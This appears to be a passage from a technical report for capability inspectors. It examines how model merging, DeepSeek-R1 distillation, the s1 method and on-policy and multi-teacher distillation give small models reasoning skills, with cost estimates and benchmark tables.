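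The argument also covers only merges with a public base model. Two specialists may each have learned something the base lacks, so testing the base can't establish an upper limit on what their merge can do. Hu and colleagues did not test merges of two specialists, the case that matters most for an inspector.

### Predicting a merged model's skills

None of these experiments tested whether merging can produce a hazardous practical skill. The evidence on skills comes from harmless ones and is mixed. Akiba and colleagues' merged model was much better at Japanese mathematics than its source models. Zhou and Rodolà merged two models that each answer questions about another model's internal activity, then tested whether the source models and the merged models could find a secret word that the other model was hiding. The source models succeeded at most 9.5 percent of the time and the merged models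 at most 12.6 percent, while a model trained on both sources' tasks together reached 23.7 percent.

The researchers looked for the combination of the two task vectors that came closest to the jointly trained model's:

minimise ‖τ_joint − ατ₁ − βτ₂‖² over α and β

For Qwen3 8B, the best combination accounted for only 37 percent of the joint vector's squared length. The rest lay in directions no weighted merge of the two could reach. This fits the results, though it doesn't prove that no merge could find the word as often, since a different set of weights might give the same skill. It also suggests a difference from the Japanese case, where each source model was already strong in one of the two abilities the task needed.

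Researchers also disagree about whether an inspector could rate each model separately for how well its skills would survive merging. *Will it Merge?* (2026) finds that this depends mainly on the fine-tuned model, and that skills survive better when the base model was already fairly good at them. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) describes merging as "highly unpredictable" and looks for the causes in the pair of models and the merging method. If the second view is right, the inspector would also have to examine pairs of models.

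Mencattini and colleagues' method of estimating a merge's score is a partial solution, although it still needs some answers from the merge itself. *Model Merging* defends the method's main assumption, that abilities combine in proportion, only for merges that improve on their source models. This restriction matters less because those are the merges an inspector would worry about.

Another reason separate tests can't guarantee a safe combination is that a prohibited task may require two abilities that no single system has together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a formal version of this. The proof applies to a merge only if the merged model keeps both abilities, and many of the merges above did not.

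Two other studies found such failures in practice. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models that passed safety tests individually but gave harmful answers once merged. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can misuse a combination of models even when each one is safe by itself.

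## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models: reasoning passed to small models by imitation

Unlike most merges, distillation doesn't need models with a common base. In January 2025, DeepSeek released six small models that it had trained on reasoning traces from its R1 project. Four were built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two on Meta's Llama 3 models, so none shared a base with R1. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) credits DeepSeek as the first to show that distillation from a strong teacher can greatly improve small models' reasoning.

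### How DeepSeek made the students

The students' training data was a by-product of making R1. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the process:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned its large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on a few thousand worked solutions. It then used reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program could check.
2. The resulting model wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems.
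3. DeepSeek kept only the solutions with correct answers. It also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read.
4. It added about 200,000 general examples, such as writing and translation, many of them reused from the training of an earlier model.
5. It fine-tuned each student on the whole collection, going through it two or three times.

Most of the collection was mathematics and programming:

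| Subject | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

The mathematics examples are long because their reasoning traces include checks and false starts.

The fine-tuning used the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. For a solution with tokens y₁ to y_T, this is

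loss = −(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | problem, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss falls as the student gives a higher probability to each token that the teacher generated. An older form of distillation compares the student's probabilities for every possible next token with the teacher's, so it requires access to the teacher's probabilities, not just its text.

DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the student models. It wrote that doing so could improve them substantially, but left that to other researchers. It therefore did not intend the scores below to show the most these models could do.

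### Scores in January 2025

DeepSeek tested the students on AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems, and averaged the results over 64 answers to each. It also used MATH-500, an easier mathematics test, GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. These are the scores in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
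| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
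| DeepSeek-V3-Base, same examples | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. At two bytes per weight, its file is about 3 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop, while R1 needs a server full of data-centre chips.

The second-last row shows an intermediate version of R1, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning its own large base model on the same 804,745 examples. Results depended heavily on the student model. With identical training data, scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 33.8 percent for the smallest student to 71.2 percent for the largest model. The smallest student had learned to reason through competition mathematics but could answer few graduate science questions, since guessing among the four answers would give 25 percent. It also did half as well as GPT-4o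 at programming. Science made up about 1 percent of the training tokens, so most of the larger students' knowledge of science must have come from their base models.

If a prohibited skill depends on specialist knowledge, distilling general reasoning into a small model may do little to teach it unless the model already has that knowledge. DeepSeek warns that R1's stronger reasoning could make its answers to dangerous requests more workable, but the paper doesn't report testing whether the same is true of the distilled models.

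The teacher was also a nearly finished version of R1, which scored 74.0 percent on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 78.1 percent after fine-tuning on that version's solutions. A student can outperform its teacher because the filter removes the teacher's mistakes. The difference of about one problem is only weak evidence, but an inspector shouldn't treat a teacher's average score as a strict upper limit for its students.

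Other tests show that an evaluation can easily misjudge distilled models. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested them on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten answer options per question. The 1.5B student scored 3.1 percent and the 7B student 6.7 percent, both worse than guessing. They probably often failed to answer in a form the scoring program could recognise. The 32B student scored 46.0 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for Alibaba's own chat version of the same model. On a set of reasoning puzzles, however, the student scored 81.7 percent and the chat version 56.5 percent. An inspector who used only the knowledge test might have concluded that distillation had made the model less capable.

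### What the distillation cost

The collection contains

804,745 × 5,355 ≈ 4.3 × 10⁹ tokens

so one pass through it with the 32-billion-weight student takes

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰ weights) × (4.3 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Two to three passes take between 1.7 and 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 2 × 10²¹. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the size of the pre-training dataset as 18 trillion tokens. If the 32B model trained on all of it once, pre-training took

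6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The distillation therefore used about 0.06 percent as much computation as pre-training. Generating the solutions adds little. The teacher uses 37 billion weights for each token, so generating the 4.3 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, plus an unknown amount for the solutions DeepSeek threw away.

DeepSeek also gives costs in dollars, assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each H800 data-centre chip. It puts the total for R1 at $294,000:

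| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an earlier experimental model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The total doesn't include the students' training, which can be estimated. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak, the 32B student needed around 1,400 chip-hours. That would have cost about $3,000 and taken an eight-chip server a little over a week. Training all six students would have cost about $12,000.

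The $294,000 is only part of what R1 cost, because it leaves out the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3-Base. American companies also allege that DeepSeek distilled their models, in which case those companies would have paid for some of the work. But a developer who has access to a teacher and a collection of problems to give it could make a student for roughly $13,000 at DeepSeek's prices, without paying any of these earlier costs.

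### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek checked whether the 32B student could have learned to reason as well without a teacher. It took the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. These are the results in percent:

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
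|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The way DeepSeek's reinforcement learning works helps to explain the difference. At each step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, a solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The method then compared each solution with the others for the same problem:

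advantage = (reward − average of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right solutions have an advantage of 1.73, so training makes them more likely, and the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.58, so training makes them less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

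A distilled student learns from solutions the teacher has already written, so it doesn't have to find them itself. It also gets a correction at every token, while reinforcement learning gives one result for a whole solution that may be thousands of tokens long. These differences may explain why DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion weights failed. As their answers got longer, the models repeated themselves and didn't become more accurate.

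Reinforcement learning probably took more computation too. Over 10,000 steps, the model generated more than 5 million solutions. If they were as long on average as the distillation examples, generating them and training on them took about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly three times as much as the distillation.

DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by its method of reinforcement learning "may not even achieve the performance of distillation". That was a reasonable conclusion from its own experiment, but it doesn't hold for reinforcement learning in general. Alibaba later used reinforcement learning to make QwQ-32B from the same base model, and Hariri and colleagues note that the company reports results comparable to R1's. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DeepSeek's 32B student with DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, also trained from that base by reinforcement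 learning. On three easier mathematics tests, the DAPO model averaged 93.6 percent and DeepSeek's student 91.4 percent.

Distillation was therefore the quicker way to make a small reasoning model in January 2025, and it needed less expertise. But a rule that only kept developers from using strong teacher models would not have prevented such models. A capable developer could have reached a similar level without a teacher, at least in subjects where a program can check the answers.

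### What an inspector would have found a month earlier

An inspector who tested the ordinary chat versions of the public Qwen and Llama models on competition mathematics in December 2024 would have found them weak. Even Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's specialist mathematics model from August 2024, scored only 7.9 percent on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's tests. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved none of the AIME 2025 problems in eight attempts at each. The student model that DeepSeek made from the 8B Llama base model scored 50.4 percent on AIME 2024.

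Asking a model for many answers and taking the most frequent is a common way to get more out of it, but it would not have helped much. With 64 answers per problem, it raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. Answer length was another obstacle. The Qwen2.5 chat models could write at most 8,192 tokens, and the Qwen Team notes that models usually produced fewer than 2,000 after chat training. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens on a set of competition problems from 2024, and more than 18,000 on the hardest. An inspector using Qwen's normal settings would not have seen reasoning of that length.

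Before DeepSeek released its distilled models, Alibaba had released QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental reasoning model that scored 50.0 percent on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's tests. An inspector who had looked at this model as well as the ordinary chat versions would have known that an open model with 32 billion weights could reason at length. The distilled 32B model's score of 72.6 percent would still have surprised them, but much less.

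The base models had also been trained on a great deal of mathematics. The Qwen Team added specialised mathematics and programming data to Qwen2.5's pre-training, including examples generated by other Qwen models. The two smallest Qwen students started from Qwen2.5-Math models, which were pre-trained further on more than 1 trillion tokens of mathematics, according to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025). That is more than 75 times as many tokens as in three passes through DeepSeek's collection.

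DeepSeek's reinforcement learning experiment is the best evidence of what was latent in the 32B model. The model saw no teacher's solutions during that training and reached 47.0 percent by building only on its own successful attempts. Because Qwen2.5's pre-training data might already have contained reasoning traces from other models, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. After training, it scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024 and 18.1 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 percent for Alibaba's chat version. A model that had probably never seen such traces therefore had some latent ability to reason.

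It is less clear how much of the remaining improvement came from the teacher. QwQ-32B's later success suggests that the Qwen base model could have achieved most of it without one. DeepSeek ran no such experiment on Llama, and the chat model's complete failure on AIME 2025 makes it more plausible that the Llama student learned something new. Later experiments with a thousand examples or fewer have widened this dispute.

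An inspector would find it hard to detect a latent ability of this kind, even if it is there. Better prompts would not have been enough, and detecting it would have required fine-tuning the models and testing them again. The obvious way to do this in December 2024 was to distil QwQ-32B-Preview, which would probably have produced scores nearer to 50 percent than to 70. The result would have been out of date as soon as DeepSeek released a better teacher.

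### Small reasoning models in 2026

DeepSeek's smallest student is now well behind other models of its size. Hariri and colleagues tested 20 model configurations on 120 problems from four mathematics competitions held in 2024 and 2025, with 80 answers to each problem. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | Weights (billions) | Training after the base model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
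| DeepSeek's Qwen student | 1.5 | Distillation from R1 | 25.3 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron | 1.5 | Fine-tuning on synthetic data | 40.7 |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 | Distillation from QwQ-32B | 43.4 |
| OpenR1-Distill | 7 | Distillation from R1 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation | 66.6 |

The student's score is close to the 28.9 percent that DeepSeek reported for AIME 2024, although three of the four competitions took place after the student's release or shortly before it. The original result is therefore unlikely to have come from memorised answers.

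OpenThinker3's developers did not check whether the teacher's answers in its training data were correct. In their earlier experiments, such checks had helped students with 32 billion weights but harmed those with 7 billion. Unlike an evolutionary search for a good merge, distillation may not need an automatic test of the desired skill. A developer could therefore try to distil a skill that is difficult to score, if the teacher is good enough and will answer the questions.

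Small models also do well on problems that are too recent to be in their training data. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights from a family released in 2025, scores 55.0 percent on AIME 2026.

In November 2025, the Chinese company Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B, which it had made from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the same base model that DeepSeek used for its smallest student. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that VibeThinker scored 80.3 percent on AIME 2024, slightly above the original R1 and 51 points above DeepSeek's student. The base model hadn't changed since 2024, so even an inspector who had distilled R1 into it and tested the result would have greatly underestimated what further training could achieve.

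Small models' knowledge has improved more slowly than their reasoning. VibeThinker-1.5B scored 46.7 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5 percent for R1. Its successor, released in June 2026, has 3 billion weights. According to *VibeThinker-3B* (2026), it scored 91.4 percent on AIME 2025, ahead of the 87.5 percent for DeepSeek's updated R1-0528, but only 70.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, where R1-0528 scored 81.0. If prohibited skills follow the same pattern, small models will first become dangerous at tasks that mostly need reasoning and have answers a program can check, such as finding flaws in software. They would take longer to become dangerous at tasks that need a lot of specialist knowledge, though the gap on GPQA Diamond is already much narrower than it was for DeepSeek's smallest student.

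## How little data and computation distillation needs: s1 and later methods

DeepSeek trained its small student models on about 800,000 examples. The same month, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) got much of the same improvement in a 32-billion-weight model from only 1,000 examples.

### A thousand examples

The researchers collected 59,029 questions, mostly competition mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They took 384 questions directly from sources they trusted and chose the rest in three steps:

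1. They removed failed and badly formatted examples, which left 51,581.
2. They removed every question that Alibaba's 7B or 32B Qwen2.5 chat model could already answer, which left 24,496.
3. They repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question from it, favouring questions with long traces.

They then fine-tuned the 32B chat model on the 1,000 examples, going through them five times. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, it would cost about $14. The examples contain 4.7 million tokens, so the training took roughly

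6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰ weights) × (5 × 4.7 × 10⁶ tokens) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is about a millionth of the computation used to pre-train the model, and less than a four-hundredth of what DeepSeek used to distil its 32B student. The figure excludes the computation Gemini used to generate the traces. The researchers favoured long traces, so Gemini had to generate the whole pool, more than 200 million tokens, before they could select from it.

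The table compares the selected examples with other training sets. Scores are in percent.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, no further training | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Random choice from the pool | 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| Even spread over subjects | 1,000 | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| s1's selection | 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
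| Whole pool | 59,029 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's student | about 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Training on the whole pool took 394 chip-hours, more than 50 times as many as training on the selected thousand examples, and the resulting model solved one more AIME problem out of 30. With so few problems the comparison is rough, and the paper's 95 percent confidence interval runs from the whole-pool model being 13 percentage points worse to it being 20 points better. A model trained on a random thousand examples solved four fewer problems than the one trained on the selected thousand, so careful selection probably mattered.

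The s1 paper also describes a way to improve the finished model's results without further training. When the model would end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model often then finds a mistake. This raised the AIME 2024 score from 50.0 to 56.7 percent, but repeating it beyond that point did not help.

A week after releasing s1, the researchers replaced Gemini's traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1 for the same 1,000 questions. The score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, close to the 49.6 percent they list for DeepSeek's 32B student. So a better teacher made a large difference.

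### Latent or transferred skill

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 had already gained the ability to reason from the large amount of reasoning data in its pre-training, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the experiment. Other researchers argue that distillation can give a student model skills that its base model lacked.

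Inspectors need to know whether distillation draws out a latent skill or transfers a new one, because better testing of the base model can find only a latent skill. s1's recipe needs so little data and computation that inspectors can use it to test for latent skill, by fine-tuning each model on a thousand good traces and measuring what it can do. For transferred skill, they have to know which teacher models a developer has access to.

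The recipe alone is not enough to settle the question, because it is itself a form of distillation. It is also easy to get wrong. In one run, the researchers cut off training examples at 4,096 tokens, which shortened 74 percent of them, and the model scored 30 percent on AIME 2024 instead of 50 percent.

Some of the evidence from s1 supports the latent view. An automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 solutions correct, so the model was probably learning a way of working more than mathematics. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared models' word choices before and after fine-tuning on long traces, and found the largest changes in words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". The improvement with R1's traces is harder to explain this way, although R1 may be better at bringing out abilities the model already has.

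A stricter test is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. If it has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. But a correct answer may be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time.

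In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. To check whether the base model was just guessing, the researchers read its working on AIME problems it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution in five of the six clear cases. By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7B student stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) also reports a substantial rise in pass@k after distillation into a small model.

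In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) examined what the teacher had contributed. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two students built on it, DeepSeek's and their own. They trained their student only on a teacher's solutions to problems that the base model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts, so in principle it learned reasoning habits but no new mathematics. It scored 68 percent on MATH-500, compared with 60 percent for the base model, but the base model caught up when both had many attempts. DeepSeek's student stayed ahead even with many attempts. On AIME 2025, it solved 70.0 percent of the problems within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7 percent and did no better with 512.

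Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can do only when it brings new knowledge. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new knowledge, though, because DeepSeek's student also had a different teacher and more than 25 times as many examples. Its lead on AIME 2025 is also small, at four problems.

A model can also gain new skills without solving more problems in total. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during reinforcement learning. Models learned to solve some problems they had failed in all 256 earlier attempts, but lost the ability to solve others. The same could have happened in Kim and colleagues' student.

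Whether a skill is already latent in the base model may depend on the subject. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes training a model with 1.7 billion weights on four subjects, with a teacher for each, and then repeating the training with one teacher and its data left out. Leaving out the mathematics teacher lowered the mathematics score by only 6.2 points, because practice in the other subjects brought out most of the skill. When the other teachers were left out, scores in their subjects fell by 20.0 points in biology, 21.0 in science and 41.2 in using software tools. Some of those losses may come from unfamiliar answer formats. Even so, mathematics, which supplies most of the evidence on distillation, seems to be the subject where skill is most likely to be latent. An inspector who concluded from mathematics that testing the base model thoroughly is enough could be badly wrong about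 biology.

The latent view explains most of the gains in mathematics that Qwen models make from training on a thousand examples. The pass@k results make it likely that large-scale distillation also adds something beyond latent ability.

Without a teacher, an inspector has limited options for finding latent skill. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B model on its own correct solutions, its score on new problems rose only from 62.6 to 63.4 percent. Reinforcement learning raised it to 74.8 percent. Giving the model many attempts is simpler, but only where a program can check the answers.

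### Small students can learn less from strong teachers

Long traces don't suit every student. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. In one comparison, the solutions were either long reasoning traces or short conventional ones. In another, they came from either a 72B or a 3B teacher. These are some of the students' average scores on five mathematics tests, in percent:

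| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
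| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

All five students with 3 billion weights or fewer did worse with long traces, and all the larger students did better. The teacher's size had a weaker effect. The large teacher was worse only for the three smallest students, and both 3B models learned slightly more from it.

This fits the latent view, since a tiny model may have little reasoning to bring out. But the problem depends on more than size. The gap was smaller for a 1.5B model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, and DeepSeek's smallest student, which also started from a mathematics model, learned from long traces when it had 800,000 examples. Mixing long traces with short solutions also helped. With one long trace for every four short solutions, the 3B Qwen model reached 45.9 percent, higher than with either kind alone. So if a small model fails after one round of fine-tuning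 on long traces, an inspector shouldn't treat that as proof that it has no reasoning to bring out.

### On-policy distillation

In plain imitation, the student sees only the teacher's text. It never practises recovering from its own mistakes, because those mistakes aren't in the training data. On-policy distillation reverses the roles: the student writes an answer, and the teacher scores every token of it. Imitation, as in DeepSeek's fine-tuning, minimises the average of −log P_student(token) over the teacher's text. On-policy distillation instead minimises

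on-policy loss = average over the student's text of [log P_student(token) − log P_teacher(token)]

where each P is the probability a model gives to the token after the text so far. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, this amounts to rewarding each token with

score = log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token)

Suppose the student writes a token that it gave a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives that token 0.9, the score is +0.6 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3 and training makes it less likely. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning had no such token-by-token feedback.

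The method needs more access than imitation does. The teacher has to supply probabilities for text it didn't write, which is easy with the teacher's weights but may be impossible through a service that returns only finished answers. In the usual form, both models must also split text into the same tokens. The student has to generate new answers throughout training, and *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) points out that for agents this also means running live software environments.

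In return, on-policy distillation needs fewer examples than reinforcement learning. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model to match specialist teachers. It levelled off near the teachers' scores after about 25,000 examples in following instructions and 30,000 in software engineering. Joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 examples in each subject to come close. The teachers added almost no time, since they only had to read the student's answers while it wrote others. But the comparison leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced the teachers, so the saving applies to a developer who already has them.

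In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) designed an experiment to separate the facts a teacher might pass on from the skills. They used 25 tables of random digits as the facts, since a model can learn these only by memorising them, and calculations that combine several look-ups as the skill. The students knew 20 of the tables and could do simple chained calculations, where each step uses the previous result, but could hardly ever solve branching ones, which require holding one result in reserve while working out another.

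One teacher had learned to solve branching calculations, and a second had learned the five missing tables. After on-policy distillation from the first, the students solved 79.1 percent of calculations with branch arrangements that were new to them, compared with 0.7 percent in a control group. After distillation from the second, they correctly answered only 13.1 percent of simple questions about the missing tables.

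The loss function explains much of this. If the student gives the right digit almost no chance, it practically never writes it and so gets no reward for it. Low scores make the wrong digits less likely but don't show which digit is right. When Tang and Yang switched to a loss that, like imitation, gives full weight to whatever the teacher rates as most likely, one model's score on the missing tables rose from 11 to 54 percent and another's from 33 to 94 percent.

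The pattern was similar with real questions, though the evidence is thinner. One teacher correctly answered 84.6 percent of questions about events in 2026, but its student scored only 9.6 percent after training, slightly below its starting score. A mathematics teacher raised its student's score from 17.4 to 23.9 percent, or 13 more problems out of 201.

This is good evidence that distillation can pass on skill in combining facts, not just new wording. It doesn't fully rule out the latent view, because the base models had probably seen nested arithmetic in pre-training. If prohibited skills work the same way, on-policy distillation is more of a concern for a model that already has the dangerous knowledge but can't yet combine it. Plain imitation can also transfer the knowledge itself, if the teacher's outputs contain it.

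### Several teachers for one student

Training one student with several teachers might give it a combination of skills that no single teacher had. By 2026, developers commonly combined specialist models this way or by merging them. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several recent models trained with multiple teachers, including DeepSeek-V4, which had more than ten. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven teachers.

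The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives a detailed account of one such model, made by the Chinese company Xiaomi. MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion weights and uses 15 billion for each token. Its developers first fine-tuned a general model. They then used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as search, programming, tool use, mathematics and safety. Finally, the general model answered questions from all these areas, and the specialist for each question's subject scored every token. The developers could add a reward for a correct final answer, so that

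total score = log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token) + α × (reward for the answer)

where α sets the weight of the added reward. These are some of the results in percent:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
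| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student matched or slightly beat the best teacher on most tests, but gained only a third of the search specialist's advantage. It combined nearly all the specialists' skills in one file. But each test mainly measures one specialist's subject, so the scores can't show whether the student could do a task that required two specialists' skills at once.

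Ma and colleagues, several of whom work at Xiaomi, compared the method with the alternatives on the 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model. The last column shows what share of the gap between the starting model and the specialists each method closed, averaged over three subjects. The other scores are in percent.

| Method | AIME 2026 | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
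| Starting model | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Separate specialists | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 94% |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Merging by task arithmetic | 64.0 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 86% |
| Imitation of the specialists' answers | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Merging by plain average | 59.6 | 53.7 | 39.6 | 33% |

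Task arithmetic came within 8 points of distillation with almost no computation, so if a rule made multi-teacher distillation harder, developers would still have a good substitute. Some developers use both methods. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes merging five specialists to make the student and then using the same five as its teachers. Multi-teacher distillation shares one of merging's limits. Ma and colleagues found that training was stable only when the teachers and the student came from the same starting model.

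Evidence that teachers' skills combine is mixed. The most encouraging result is in *MOPD-Router* (2026), which lets several specialists score different parts of the same answer. In one example, the mathematics teacher had the most influence during numerical reasoning, the programming teacher while the student checked its work in Python, and the instruction-following teacher over the layout of the answer. Using all the teachers, instead of only the one for the question's subject, raised overall scores by 2.4 and 2.8 points in two small models. Students also beat teachers of the same size in mathematics and programming. So a specialist in one subject can help a student with another, but the gains are small, and the teachers could already do these tasks to some extent.

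*Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) combines teachers by a method that resembles task arithmetic. The method subtracts the base model's token scores from each teacher's, which leaves only what the specialist training changed, and adds these changes to the student's starting scores. It seemed most useful when several teachers scored the same answer, and it made little difference when each question had a single teacher.

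Other experiments found interference between teachers. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), a student with several teachers did no better than one taught by the best single specialist, because feedback on following instructions outweighed feedback on mathematics, though rescaling the feedback helped. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that a student with four teachers did worse than the relevant specialist on one kind of puzzle.

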